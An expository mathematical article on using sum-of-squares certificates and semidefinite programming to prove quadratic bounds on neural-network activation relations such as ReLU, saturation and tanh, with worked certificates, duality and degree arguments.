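# Sum-of-squares certificates for quadratic bounds on neural-network relations

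## Quadratic bounds, regions and sums of squares

A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a fixed function of one variable, the activation function, to each result. Weighted sums are easy to reason about, but activation functions make a network's behaviour hard to bound. To prove a property of a network, such as that a controller's commands stay within limits for every admissible sensor reading, people therefore often replace each activation function with a few inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy, and reason from the inequalities alone. If the inequalities are quadratic, the last step is a standard convex optimization problem. But each inequality must hold at every point the network can reach, since one exception would invalidate the proof. Sum-of-squares certificates prove such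 inequalities through an algebraic identity, which a computer searches for and anyone can then check by expanding brackets.

### The question

Call the number that enters a neuron's activation function its preactivation, x, and the number that leaves it its postactivation, y. The pairs (x, y) that can occur together form a relation. For a single neuron the relation is the graph of the activation function; for a whole network, x and y are vectors and the relation is the graph of the map from input to output. A quadratic bound on the relation is an inequality q(x, y) ≥ 0 in which q has degree two. For a single neuron that means

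q(x, y) = ax² + by² + cxy + dx + ey + f,

with six coefficients to choose. The control literature calls the same thing a quadratic constraint.

The bound has to hold only for real x and y in a region, a set defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities (a semialgebraic set). The region is usually bounded, because limiting a trained network's inputs also limits the range of each neuron's preactivations. Engineers find that range by bound propagation, which passes intervals or linear bounds through the network layer by layer. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) fits quadratic bounds to such an interval because the textbook bounds, which come from broad properties of a function over the whole real line, can be loose there.

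So the question is whether q ≥ 0 at every point of the region. A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false bound, and complete if it certifies every true one. Methods here must be sound but can be incomplete, and much of the theory concerns how incomplete they are.

Evaluating q at many points of the region can quickly expose a false bound but cannot prove a true one. For example, take the activation function ReLU, which outputs x for positive x and 0 otherwise, and the candidate q = y² − y + 0.24. At every integer x from −5 to 5, q is at least 0.24, but at x = 0.5 it is −0.01. A finer grid would catch this candidate, but for any finite sample one can choose numbers a < b between two neighbouring positive sample points, and (y − a)(y − b) is then positive at every sample point and negative between a and b. Sampling can prove a bound if one also has a proven limit on how fast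 q changes between sample points. Khalife and colleagues use samples to propose candidates, and state that a good fit at finitely many points guarantees nothing about the rest of the graph.

### Three activation functions

A proof by polynomial identities needs the region in polynomial form. How easily one gets it depends on the activation function.

ReLU is the convenient case. Its graph consists of exactly the points with

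y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y(x − y) = 0.

The equation forces y = 0 or y = x, and the two inequalities select whichever is larger. All three conditions have degree at most two. Zheng (2023), in *SOS applications in control and machine learning*, uses them to rewrite the verification of an entire ReLU network as an optimization problem with only quadratic constraints. Khalife and colleagues replace the equation with y(x − y) ≥ 0, which is equivalent here because y ≥ 0 and x − y ≤ 0 already make the product at most zero, so it must equal zero.

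A list of polynomials that defines a region is called a description of it, and one region has many descriptions. For example, {x + 5 ≥ 0, 5 − x ≥ 0} and {25 − x² ≥ 0} both describe the interval from −5 to 5. A certificate is built from the polynomials on the list, so two descriptions of the same region can differ in what they allow one to prove.

Unit saturation copies its input between −1 and 1 and holds it at the nearer limit outside. It models an actuator that can only push so hard; Khalife and colleagues apply it to a car suspension whose control force stops at 100 newtons. On the interval from −5 to 5 the graph is a union of three line segments:

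- y = −1 with −5 ≤ x ≤ −1
- y = x with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- y = 1 with 1 ≤ x ≤ 5

A bound holds on the graph exactly when it holds on each of the three segments, so we verify it separately on each segment, which is a region with a simple description.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. It is not semialgebraic, meaning that polynomial equations and inequalities cannot describe its graph exactly. Kim, Gehret and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiomatic Positivstellensätze for Function Algebras over Ordered Fields* that the smooth sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is not semialgebraic, whereas ReLU is semialgebraic but not smooth. The result for tanh follows because tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1. It also follows from how fast tanh approaches 1. If a curve satisfies a polynomial equation and approaches the line y = 1 without reaching it, the gap shrinks no faster than some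 power of 1/x, but 1 − tanh(x) shrinks like 2e⁻²ˣ, which is faster than any such power. Restricting tanh to a short interval does not help, because tanh is analytic, so a polynomial equation that held on a short piece of the graph would hold on all of it. The bound can instead be verified on a slightly thicker region, a band that provably contains the graph, built around a polynomial approximation.

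### A bound as a matrix

All three activation functions satisfy the inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0, the sector bound. It holds exactly when y lies between 0 and x, so the points that satisfy it form a double wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. As with any quadratic in x and y, one can write it as a symmetric 3×3 matrix acting on the vector (x, y, 1):

```
             [ 0    ½    0 ]  [ x ]
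[ x  y  1 ]  [ ½   −1    0 ]  [ y ]   =   xy − y²
             [ 0    0    0 ]  [ 1 ]
```

The coefficients of x² and y² and the constant go on the diagonal. Each remaining coefficient is halved, because its entry appears twice in a symmetric matrix.

The sector bound is true but weak. At x = 5 it allows every y from 0 to 5, whereas saturation gives 1 and tanh gives about 0.9999. Adding the bound 1 − y² ≥ 0, whose matrix has 0, −1 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, narrows the range to between 0 and 1. In general, the points that satisfy a family of valid bounds form a set that contains the relation and is usually larger than it. Khalife and colleagues search for families whose sets fit the relation more tightly.

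Each single bound also has a margin, the smallest value that q takes on the region. The sector bound has margin zero on all three graphs, since it holds with equality at the origin. On the graph of tanh over the interval from −20 to 20, the bound 1 − y² ≥ 0 has a positive margin of only about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

People want quadratics because of their matrix form. A symmetric matrix A is positive semidefinite if wᵀAw ≥ 0 for every vector w. This is equivalent to all its eigenvalues being nonnegative, and also to A factoring as VᵀV for some real matrix V. A semidefinite program (SDP) is an optimization problem with a linear objective in which some matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must be positive semidefinite. *Lectures on Nonnegative Polynomials and Sums of Squares* (2021) introduces an SDP as a linear program that also allows positive semidefinite constraints. SDPs are convex, and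 general-purpose solvers handle them well at moderate sizes.

Suppose a network has a few hundred neurons, each with a few verified quadratic bounds. Let ξ be the vector containing the network's inputs, all its postactivations and the constant 1. Each neuron's preactivation is a weighted sum of entries of ξ, so substituting it into the neuron's bound gives a quadratic inequality ξᵀMξ ≥ 0 with a known matrix M. If we multiply each inequality by a weight λ ≥ 0 and add them, the sum is nonnegative at every ξ the network can produce. To prove that an output never exceeds some number, we choose a matrix S so that ξᵀSξ equals the output minus that number. We then look for weights that make the sum of all the λM and S negative semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic form is nowhere positive. With such weights, the total is at most zero and the weighted bounds are nonnegative at every ξ the network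 can produce, so ξᵀSξ is at most zero there and the output never exceeds the number. The weights enter linearly, so a single SDP searches over all of them. An extra valid bound cannot invalidate this argument, because its weight may be zero, but it does make the program larger.

### Sums of squares and the Gram matrix

A polynomial p is a sum of squares (SOS) if p = f₁² + … + fₘ² for some polynomials f₁, …, fₘ with real coefficients. Such a polynomial is never negative, and the polynomials fₖ serve as a proof of this.

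Finding the squares is again a problem about matrices. JuMP's *Sum-of-Squares Programming*, a page of documentation for an optimization package, begins with the quadratic

x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 5x₂² + 4x₂x₃ + x₃² = (x₁ + x₂)² + (2x₂ + x₃)²,

where the two squares come from a factorization VᵀV of the quadratic's 3×3 matrix, one square for each row of V. The factorization does not depend on what the three variables stand for. Put the monomials x₁, x₁x₂ and x₂ in their places, and the same matrix proves that a polynomial of degree four is a sum of squares: it equals (x₁ + x₁x₂)² + (2x₁x₂ + x₂)².

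The general method reverses this substitution. Given p of degree 2d, let v be the vector of all monomials of degree at most d. A Gram matrix of p is a symmetric matrix Q with p = vᵀQv, and p is SOS exactly when some Gram matrix of p is positive semidefinite. If p is the sum of the fₖ², and V is the matrix whose rows are the coefficients of the fₖ, then Q = VᵀV is a positive semidefinite Gram matrix of p. Conversely, any positive semidefinite Gram matrix of p factors as VᵀV, and the rows of V are the coefficients of polynomials whose squares sum to p.

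Parrilo and Peretz (2018), in *A geometric inequality for circle packings*, illustrate the method with

F = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴.

Every term has degree four, so the monomials of degree two are enough, and v = (x², y², xy). Write qᵢⱼ for the entries of Q. Expanding vᵀQv and comparing coefficients with F gives five linear equations:

- x⁴: q₁₁ = 2
- y⁴: q₂₂ = 5
- x³y: 2q₁₃ = 2
- xy³: 2q₂₃ = 0
- x²y²: q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = −1

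A symmetric 3×3 matrix has six free entries, so one degree of freedom remains. It arises because x²y² is a product of entries of v in two ways, as x² times y² and as xy times xy. Put q₁₂ = t, and then q₃₃ = −1 − 2t. Every value of t gives a correct identity F = vᵀQv, but not every value gives a proof. With t = 0 the matrix has −1 on its diagonal, so it cannot be positive semidefinite. Working out the determinants shows that Q is positive semidefinite exactly when t lies between −3 and (5 − √65)/4, which is about −0.77. Parrilo and Peretz take t = −3:

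```
      [  2   −3    1 ]                          1   [ 2   −3    1 ]
Q  =  [ −3    5    0 ]  =  LᵀL,   with   L  =  ——   [ 0    1    3 ]
      [  1    0    5 ]                         √2
```

The two rows of L are the coefficients of the two squares:

F = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

Expanding the right-hand side confirms this, since the xy³ terms cancel and the x²y² terms add up to ½(1 − 12 + 9) = −1. Choosing t = −2 would also have worked, but with three squares instead of two, because the number of squares needed equals the rank of Q. A larger polynomial has too many free entries to handle by hand, so an SDP solver searches for values that make Q positive semidefinite.

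The amount of computation grows with the size of Q. For n variables and degree 2d, the vector v has (n + d)!/(n! d!) entries. With a hundred variables, that is 101 entries for a quadratic and 5,151 for a quartic, which is another reason to keep network arguments quadratic. The polynomial that Parrilo and Peretz needed for an inequality about three triangles has four variables and degree 20. Without simplification, it requires a 1001 × 1001 matrix subject to 10,626 equations. Because most of the polynomial's possible coefficients are zero, the matrix could be reduced to 137 × 137, and the polynomial's symmetries then split the problem into 14 coupled pieces no larger than 11 × 11. The solver's decimal output suggested a solution with integer coefficients, and the published proof is a sum of five squares that a reader can check without knowing that a solver was used.

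The squares can be found by any method, including guessing. Zuo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations*, train a language model to guess the squares, use symbolic computation to repair the guess into an exact identity, and check the result with the proof assistant Lean. Because of this check, a poor guess wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem.

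### Nonnegative is not the same as SOS

Every SOS polynomial is nonnegative everywhere. The converse holds for quadratics. Suppose q(x, y) ≥ 0 at every point of the plane, and let Q be its 3×3 matrix. For a vector w = (a, b, s) with s ≠ 0,

wᵀQw = s² · q(a/s, b/s) ≥ 0,

and by continuity the inequality extends to s = 0. So Q is positive semidefinite, it factors as VᵀV, and q is a sum of squares of affine functions. The argument is the same for any number of variables. In their textbook *Semidefinite Optimization and Convex Algebraic Geometry*, Blekherman, Parrilo and Thomas (2012) add the computational side: ordinary matrix factorization decides in polynomial time whether a quadratic is nonnegative everywhere, while from degree four on the same question is NP-hard as the number of variables grows, so that nobody expects a fast general method. Asking whether the polynomial is SOS, by contrast,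 leads to an SDP whose size grows only polynomially in the number of variables, for a fixed degree.

That bargain has a price, which David Hilbert identified in 1888. Nonnegative and SOS coincide in exactly three cases:

- polynomials in one variable, of any degree
- quadratics, in any number of variables
- polynomials of degree four in two variables

For every other combination of degree and number of variables, some nonnegative polynomial is not a sum of squares. Hilbert gave no explicit example, and the first appeared only in 1967, when Theodore Motzkin published

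M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

M has two variables and degree six, just outside Hilbert's list. It is nonnegative because the arithmetic mean of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². It is zero when x and y are each ±1.

To see that M is not SOS, suppose it were a sum of squares fₖ², where each fₖ has degree at most three. On the line y = 0, M equals 1, so the squares fₖ(x, 0)² add up to a constant and no fₖ can contain the monomials x, x² or x³. The line x = 0 rules out y, y² and y³ in the same way. Each fₖ can then contain only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy², and the only product of two of these that gives x²y² is the square of xy. The coefficient of x²y² in the sum is therefore a sum of squares of real numbers and cannot be negative, which contradicts its value of −3 in M.

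This argument barely depends on the constant 1, so adding a constant to M does not make it SOS. *Minimizing Polynomial Functions* notes that subtracting a constant, whether positive or negative, never makes the polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² SOS, even though the polynomial never falls below −1. An optimization method that uses SOS to find the best lower bound would therefore return no bound for this polynomial.

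Failing the SOS test is thus no evidence that a polynomial takes negative values. It need not be the end of the search for a proof either. Emil Artin showed in 1927 that every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares of rational functions, that is, of quotients of polynomials. For Motzkin's polynomial it is enough to multiply by (x² + y²)²:

(x² + y²)² M = (x² − y²)² + x²y²(x² + y² + 1)(x² + y² − 2)².

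Multiplying out the factor x² + y² + 1 on the right-hand side gives a sum of squares. The factor on the left is positive everywhere except at the origin, where M equals 1.

A quadratic bound q ≥ 0 that holds on the whole plane avoids these difficulties, but it is useless because it excludes no point (x, y) and so gives no information about the activation function. For a useful bound, q must be negative somewhere outside the region. For example, the sector bound takes the value −1 at (0, 1), so its matrix has a negative eigenvalue, about −1.21. Testing whether q alone is SOS would therefore reject every useful bound, whether or not it holds on the region.

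The difficulty of a quadratic bound therefore comes from the region, so the proof must use it. If polynomial inequalities gⱼ ≥ 0 describe the region, a certificate is an identity q = σ₀ + Σ σⱼgⱼ in which σ₀ and the multipliers σⱼ are SOS. When all the multipliers are nonnegative constants, control engineers call the method the S-procedure. Multipliers of higher degree make the identity more flexible, but they also raise the degree of σ₀ beyond two, where Hilbert's distinction starts to matter. Nonnegative polynomials that are not SOS first appear at degree six for a single activation function, which has two variables x and y, and at degree four when there are three or more variables.

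## The certificate with multipliers and what it proves

To find a certificate for q ≥ 0 on a region described by g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₘ ≥ 0, we look for SOS multipliers σ₁, …, σₘ such that the difference

q − σ₁g₁ − … − σₘgₘ

is also SOS. This difference is the σ₀ of the certificate. Khalife and colleagues put each of their candidate bounds through this feasibility problem.

At any point in the region, every σⱼgⱼ is a product of two nonnegative numbers, so q is a sum of nonnegative numbers. Outside the region some gⱼ is negative, so σⱼgⱼ and q can be negative too, as a useful bound requires. A constant multiplier gives an inequality the same weight everywhere, while a polynomial multiplier can be large in one part of the region and close to zero in another. Parrilo (2003), in *Semidefinite programming relaxations for semialgebraic problems*, explains such identities as a way to derive new inequalities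 by multiplying known ones by something nonnegative, adding the results, and searching over all the combinations at once.

If the description also contains an equation h = 0, its multiplier τ can be any polynomial, whatever its sign, because τh is zero at every point of the region. Splitting the equation into h ≥ 0 and −h ≥ 0, with SOS multipliers σ₊ and σ₋, leads to the same rule. Together the two inequalities contribute (σ₊ − σ₋)h, and every polynomial is a difference of two squares:

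τ = ((τ + 1)/2)² − ((τ − 1)/2)².

Such equations are common in robotics. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) replaces cos θ and sin θ with new variables c and s, which satisfy c² + s² − 1 = 0. This equation enters the certificates with an unrestricted multiplier.

### From the identity to a semidefinite program

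The unknowns so far are polynomials of any degree, but a solver needs a finite list of numbers. Parrilo showed that fixing the degrees makes the search an SDP. The construction has five steps.

1. Choose a degree for each multiplier, and let vⱼ be the vector of all monomials up to half that degree. Choose v₀ in the same way, with a degree high enough for σ₀ to match q and all the products.
2. Write σⱼ = vⱼᵀQⱼvⱼ for j = 0, …, m, where the entries of the symmetric matrices Qⱼ are unknown. For an equation, the unknowns are simply the coefficients of τ.
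3. Expand σ₀ + Σ σⱼgⱼ + τh and collect the terms by monomial. Each coefficient is linear in the unknowns, because the gⱼ and h are known polynomials.
4. Set each coefficient equal to the corresponding coefficient of q. This gives one linear equation per monomial.
5. Require every Qⱼ to be positive semidefinite.

For step 4, *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) assigns each monomial a matrix of zeros and ones that marks which entries of the Gram matrix add up to that monomial's coefficient.

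For a sense of size, take the ReLU graph on the interval from −1 to 1, described by

y ≥ 0,  y − x ≥ 0,  1 − x² ≥ 0,  y(x − y) = 0,

and allow multipliers of degree two. Some products then have degree four, so Q₀ is a 6×6 matrix with 21 free entries. Each of the three inequalities needs a 3×3 matrix with six free entries, and τ has six coefficients. That makes 45 unknowns and 15 linear equations, one for each monomial in x and y of degree at most four.

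The coefficients of q can also be unknowns, since they enter the equations linearly. The description cannot contain unknowns, because multiplying them by the unknown multipliers would make the equations nonlinear. Chaubey and colleagues run into this problem because they search for a polynomial that itself defines the region in which a robot is safe. Their full problem is not convex, so they split the unknowns into two groups and alternate between them, fixing one group and solving an SDP, which is convex, for the other.

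### The upper edge of the ReLU graph

On the interval from −1 to 1, the ReLU graph runs from (−1, 0) to the origin and then up to (1, 1). The straight line between its endpoints stays on or above it, which is the bound

q = (x + 1)/2 − y ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic bound whose quadratic coefficients happen to be zero. It is simple enough to certify by hand, with constant multipliers. Let α, β and μ be the nonnegative multipliers of y ≥ 0, y − x ≥ 0 and 1 − x² ≥ 0, and let λ, of either sign, be the multiplier of the equation y(x − y) = 0. Subtracting the products from q leaves a quadratic σ₀. With respect to the vector (x, y, 1), it has exactly one Gram matrix:

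```
       [     μ            −λ/2         (1 + 2β)/4   ]
Q₀  =  [   −λ/2             λ        −(1 + α + β)/2 ]
       [ (1 + 2β)/4  −(1 + α + β)/2      ½ − μ      ]
```

The whole SDP is to choose the four numbers so that this matrix is positive semidefinite.

The endpoints of the graph determine the answer. There q is zero, and since it is a sum of nonnegative terms, every term must be zero too. At (−1, 0) we have y − x = 1, so β = 0. At (1, 1) we have y = 1, so α = 0. The quadratic σ₀ is a sum of squares of affine functions that are zero at both endpoints, and the only such functions are multiples of x + 1 − 2y. So σ₀ = c(x + 1 − 2y)² for some c. Comparing the coefficients of x gives 2c = ½, hence c = ¼. The coefficients of x² then give μ = ¼, and those of y² give λ = 1. The certificate is

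(x + 1)/2 − y = ¼(x + 1 − 2y)² + y(x − y) + ¼(1 − x²).

To check it, expand the three terms on the right:

```
¼(x + 1 − 2y)²  =   ¼x²  −  xy  +  y²  +  ½x  −  y  +  ¼
y(x − y)        =           xy  −  y²
¼(1 − x²)       =  −¼x²                             +  ¼
---------------------------------------------------------
sum             =                         ½x  −  y  +  ½
```

The equation y(x − y) = 0 has multiplier 1, the inequality 1 − x² ≥ 0 has multiplier ¼, and the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x have multiplier 0. At any point of the graph with x between −1 and 1, the square and 1 − x² are nonnegative and y(x − y) is zero. So the left-hand side is nonnegative, which means y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

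Because the equation y(x − y) = 0 has a positive multiplier, the proof needs only y(x − y) ≥ 0. This inequality is the sector bound, which tanh and unit saturation also satisfy, so the same algebra proves the same upper edge for all three activation functions on this interval. The multiplier's sign depends on how one writes the equation. Zheng writes it as y(y − x) = 0, which makes the multiplier −1, and the rule for inequalities would not allow a negative multiplier.

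### One certificate per piece

A certificate may use every inequality in a region's description, so it proves the bound only at points that satisfy all of them. When a region is made of several pieces, each piece has its own list of inequalities, and a point in the region need only satisfy one list. On the saturation graph, for example, x ≥ 1 holds only on the upper flat segment, so a certificate that relies on it does not prove the bound on the other two segments. Those segments need certificates with their own multipliers, and Khalife and colleagues accept a candidate only if the feasibility problem has a solution on every piece.

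The ReLU graph can also be treated this way, as two line segments:

| Piece | Description | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | y = 0, x + 1 ≥ 0, −x ≥ 0 | (x + 1)/2 − y = ½(x + 1) − y |
| Active | y − x = 0, x ≥ 0, 1 − x ≥ 0 | (x + 1)/2 − y = ½(1 − x) − (y − x) |

In both certificates the equation has multiplier −1, one inequality has multiplier ½, and σ₀ is zero. No squares appear, so a linear program could have found these multipliers, whereas the single certificate for the whole graph needed a square and a quadratic description.

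For one neuron, the two short certificates are probably easier. But a bound that involves ten ReLU neurons at once, for example, can require up to 1,024 separate certificates, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons. The quadratic description avoids this case distinction and uses only ten equations, one for each neuron, along with their inequalities. However, the resulting SDP is larger and may have no solution at the chosen degree, even if every one of the 1,024 cases is easy.

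### The soundness argument

The conclusion that q ≥ 0 on the relation rests on three premises:

1. The region contains the relation.
2. The identity q = σ₀ + Σ σⱼgⱼ + Σ τₖhₖ holds exactly.
3. The polynomials σ₀, …, σₘ are SOS.

Given these three premises, let (x, y) be any pair in the relation. It lies in the region, so each gⱼ is nonnegative there and each hₖ is zero. The σⱼ are SOS, so they are also nonnegative at that point, which makes the right-hand side of the identity nonnegative. Because the identity is exact, q equals the right-hand side and is nonnegative too. The proof does not depend on how the multipliers were found, so errors in the solver do not matter as long as its final output satisfies the premises.

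**The region contains the relation.** A region larger than the relation keeps the argument valid but can make the bound harder or impossible to prove. Chaubey and colleagues, for example, let a variable y stand for eˣ and record only that y ≥ 0. But a region that is too small makes the proof worthless. Suppose we certify the upper edge of ReLU for x between −1 and 1, but the neuron's preactivation can reach 1.5. At (1.5, 1.5) the bound fails by 0.25, although the identity is still correct. A wrong interval from bound propagation or a sign error in the region's description could cause this. For tanh, the premise also depends on a proven limit on the approximation error.

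The extreme case is a description that contradicts itself. If someone enters x − 1 ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 by mistake, the region is empty and the two polynomials add up to −1. Then every bound has a certificate, however absurd, because

q = ((q + 1)/2)² + ((q − 1)/2)² · (−1),

and we can replace the final −1 by (x − 1) + (−x). Substituting a few known points of the relation into the description would expose this mistake at once. As with any sampling, it could not prove that the description is right.

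The identity for the ReLU edge has fractions as coefficients, and we checked by expansion that it holds exactly. A numerical solver returns rounded decimals, so the two sides usually agree only approximately.

**The multipliers are SOS.** Without this condition, an exact identity is not a proof. For example, q = x(1 − x²) is a multiplier times 1 − x², but it equals −3/8 at x = −½ because the multiplier x is negative there. Positive semidefinite Gram matrices rule out negative multipliers. Rounding can also make an eigenvalue of these matrices negative, especially if it should be exactly zero, as two of the three are for the ReLU edge.

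Even if all three premises hold, the bound concerns a mathematical relation that the deployed program may not compute exactly. For example, the bound 1 − y² ≥ 10⁻¹⁷ is true for y = tanh(x) with x between −20 and 20, because the smallest value of 1 − y² on this interval is slightly larger than 10⁻¹⁷. But in double-precision arithmetic the number closest to tanh(20) is 1, and a program that returns 1 violates the bound. ReLU involves no rounding, because it only selects the larger of two numbers, but computing the weighted sum it receives can introduce rounding errors. To cover the program, one must either widen the relation to include these errors or verify the code separately.

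### Why infeasibility refutes nothing

A solver may also report that the SDP is infeasible, meaning that no multipliers of the chosen degrees satisfy the equations. The bound may be false, in which case no choice of degrees will work. It may also be true, but the chosen degrees are too low or the description of the relation is poorly suited to the certificate.

For the upper edge of ReLU, describing the same interval differently can make the program infeasible even though the bound still holds. If we keep the bound, the region and the constant multipliers, but describe the interval by x + 1 ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 instead of 1 − x² ≥ 0, nothing in the description contains x², so the coefficient of x² in σ₀ must be zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row, so the coefficient of xy, which is −λ, is also zero. The coefficient of y² is λ, so it is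 zero too, and σ₀ must be a constant. Comparing the coefficients of y then gives −1 = α + β, which is impossible for nonnegative α and β, so the program is infeasible.

Multipliers of degree two repair this, because

1 − x² = ½(1 − x)²(1 + x) + ½(1 + x)²(1 − x).

If we substitute this into the old certificate, 1 + x has the multiplier ⅛(1 − x)² and 1 − x has the multiplier ⅛(1 + x)², both of which are squares. So changing either the description or the degree is enough to fix the original failure.

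*Some Applications of Polynomial Optimization in Operations Research and Real-Time Decision Making* (2015) notes that it is already NP-hard to decide whether a quadratic is nonnegative on a set defined by linear inequalities. So in larger problems, we should not expect every true quadratic bound to have a certificate small enough to find quickly.

### Averages that satisfy the constraints

The dual of the SDP can provide a proof of infeasibility. Suppose L is a linear map that assigns a number to every polynomial up to some degree, with L(1) = 1. Averaging a polynomial over a set of points is an example. Suppose also that L(σ₀) ≥ 0, L(σⱼgⱼ) ≥ 0 and L(τh) = 0 for all multipliers of the chosen degrees. If q had a certificate of these degrees, applying L to both sides would give L(q) ≥ 0, so an L with L(q) < 0 proves that no such certificate exists.

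Such an L exists for the failed ReLU program. Take the average over the two points (2, 2) and (−2, 0), each with weight ½. Both lie on the full ReLU graph, but neither has x between −1 and 1. Their averages are

| Polynomial | x | y | x² | xy | y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

and they satisfy everything that constant multipliers can test. The averages of y and y − x are both 1, the average of y(x − y) is 0, and the averages of x + 1 and 1 − x are both 1. Sums of squares have nonnegative averages because the points are real. But the average of (x + 1)/2 − y is −½, so no certificate with constant multipliers exists.

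The two points lie outside the interval, but their violations cancel when averaged. Both repairs prevent this. Describing the interval by 1 − x² ≥ 0 excludes the pair because the average of 1 − x² is −3. Degree-two multipliers also exclude it, because (1 − x)²(1 + x) is 3 at x = 2 and −9 at x = −2, which average to −3.

If we move the points further apart, to (t, t) and (−t, 0), the average of x is still 0, but the average of y is t/2, which can be as large as we like. So constant multipliers with this description cannot certify even y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + 1000, although that bound holds by a wide margin.

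At higher degrees, L need not come from points. Motzkin's polynomial M is nonnegative everywhere, so its average over any collection of points is nonnegative. But because M is not SOS, there is an L that is nonnegative on every sum of squares of degree six or less and negative on M. This L meets every constraint in the SDP, as an average would, but no distribution of points in the plane produces it. Parrilo attributes such functionals to the gap between nonnegative and SOS polynomials.

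A solver represents L by its values on monomials. *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization* (Balada Gaggioli, Henrion and Korda, 2026) describes the standard construction. The moment matrix contains the values of L on all products of two monomials, and it is positive semidefinite exactly when L is nonnegative on squares. Each inequality also has a localizing matrix, which contains the values of L on such products multiplied by gⱼ. Requiring all these matrices to be positive semidefinite gives an SDP whose dual is the search for SOS multipliers.

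In some borderline cases neither a certificate nor such an L exists. Parrilo (2010), in *Algebraic Optimization and Semidefinite Optimization*, explains that L comes from separating two convex sets by a hyperplane, for which one needs extra conditions such as closedness. As an example, describe the single point x = 0 by −x² ≥ 0 and try to certify x ≥ 0. For every ε > 0 there is an identity

x + ε = (√ε + x/(2√ε))² + (1/(4ε)) · (−x²),

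but its multiplier 1/(4ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks. With ε = 0 there is no certificate of any degree: σ₀ would have to equal x + σ₁x², which is negative for small negative x. There is no suitable L either, because the identities force L(x) ≥ −ε for every ε > 0. A solver may then return huge multipliers or an unclear status, even though the bound is true.

### Counterexamples

A single point of the relation where q is negative does refute a bound. For example, substituting (1, 1) shows that the bound y ≤ x/2 + 0.4 fails for ReLU, because y is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.9. This check does not depend on the degree or on how the region is described. Evaluating polynomials at (1, 1) is also an L in the sense above, and it satisfies the constraints at every degree and for every correct description. Raising the degree or rewriting the description therefore cannot produce a certificate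 for this bound.

The dual solution can lead to such a point. If L is evaluation at one point, its moment matrix has rank one, and its entries include the point's coordinates. Parrilo notes that the optimal dual matrix has rank one when the SOS relaxation is exact and nothing degenerate occurs. In the failed ReLU program, the averages come from two points, and their moment matrix has rank two. A point read from a solver's output is only a candidate until someone substitutes it into q and confirms that it belongs to the relation. The second check matters for tanh because the region is a band around the curve. A point in the band but off the curve shows that the bound fails on the band, but the bound on tanh itself may still be true.

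## How the degree of the multipliers decides what can be certified

A true bound may have no certificate with multipliers of a given degree but have one with multipliers of a higher degree. The degree needed depends on how the region is described and on the bound's margin. For a single polynomial piece of an activation function, a classical theorem gives a degree that always suffices. In several variables, generally no fixed degree always suffices, and the known results describe how fast the required degree grows as the margin shrinks.

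### Constant multipliers

At degree zero the multipliers are constants, and the method is the S-procedure. If q and all the inequalities are quadratic, σ₀ is also quadratic, and every nonnegative quadratic is SOS. So if the S-procedure fails to certify a true bound, the cause is the restriction to constant multipliers, not Hilbert's distinction between nonnegative and SOS polynomials.

When the only constraint is a single quadratic inequality, a constant multiplier is enough to certify any valid quadratic bound. This is the S-lemma, which Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971. Let q and g be quadratics in any number of variables, and suppose that g is positive at some point. Then q ≥ 0 holds wherever g ≥ 0 if and only if q − λg is SOS for some number λ ≥ 0.

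To prove this, we add a coordinate that turns both polynomials into quadratic forms, and plot the pair of values (q, g) for every vector. Lloyd Dines showed in 1941 that these pairs always form a convex cone in the plane. If the bound is true, the cone contains no pair with q < 0 and g > 0, so a line through the origin separates it from that quadrant. This line gives numbers α, λ ≥ 0, not both zero, such that αq − λg is never negative. If α were zero, g could not be positive anywhere. So α is positive, and dividing by it gives the result.

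With two inequalities there are three values to plot, and the set of triples need not be convex. The S-procedure is still sound, but it is no longer complete.

### A saturated neuron

Unit saturation shows how easily this happens. On the interval from −5 to 5, its graph satisfies

q = (5y − x)(x − y) ≥ 0,

which says that y lies between x/5 and x, and so is tighter than the sector bound. Take the upper flat segment, where y = 1 and x runs from 1 to 5. There q equals (5 − x)(x − 1), which is zero at both ends and positive in between.

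Describe the segment by y − 1 = 0, x − 1 ≥ 0 and 5 − x ≥ 0, and let α and β be constant multipliers for the two inequalities. If we set y = 1, the equation drops out whatever its multiplier is, and a certificate would require

−x² + 6x − 5 = σ₀(x, 1) + α(x − 1) + β(5 − x).

The term −x² can only come from σ₀, but that would make σ₀ negative for large x, so σ₀ would not be SOS. The averages from the previous section lead to the same conclusion. Over the two points x = 0 and x = 6, both x − 1 and 5 − x average to 2, while q is −5 at each point.

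Multipliers of degree two succeed:

q = ¼(5 − x)²(x − 1) + ¼(x − 1)²(5 − x) + (6x − 5y − 5)(y − 1).

We can check this by factoring (5 − x)(x − 1) out of the first two terms, which leaves ¼(5 − x) + ¼(x − 1) = 1. The two terms therefore sum to (5 − x)(x − 1), which is the value of q at y = 1. The last term is q minus that value.

Now describe the same segment by y − 1 = 0 and the single inequality (x − 1)(5 − x) ≥ 0. The constant 1 is enough:

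q = (x − 1)(5 − x) + (6x − 5y − 5)(y − 1).

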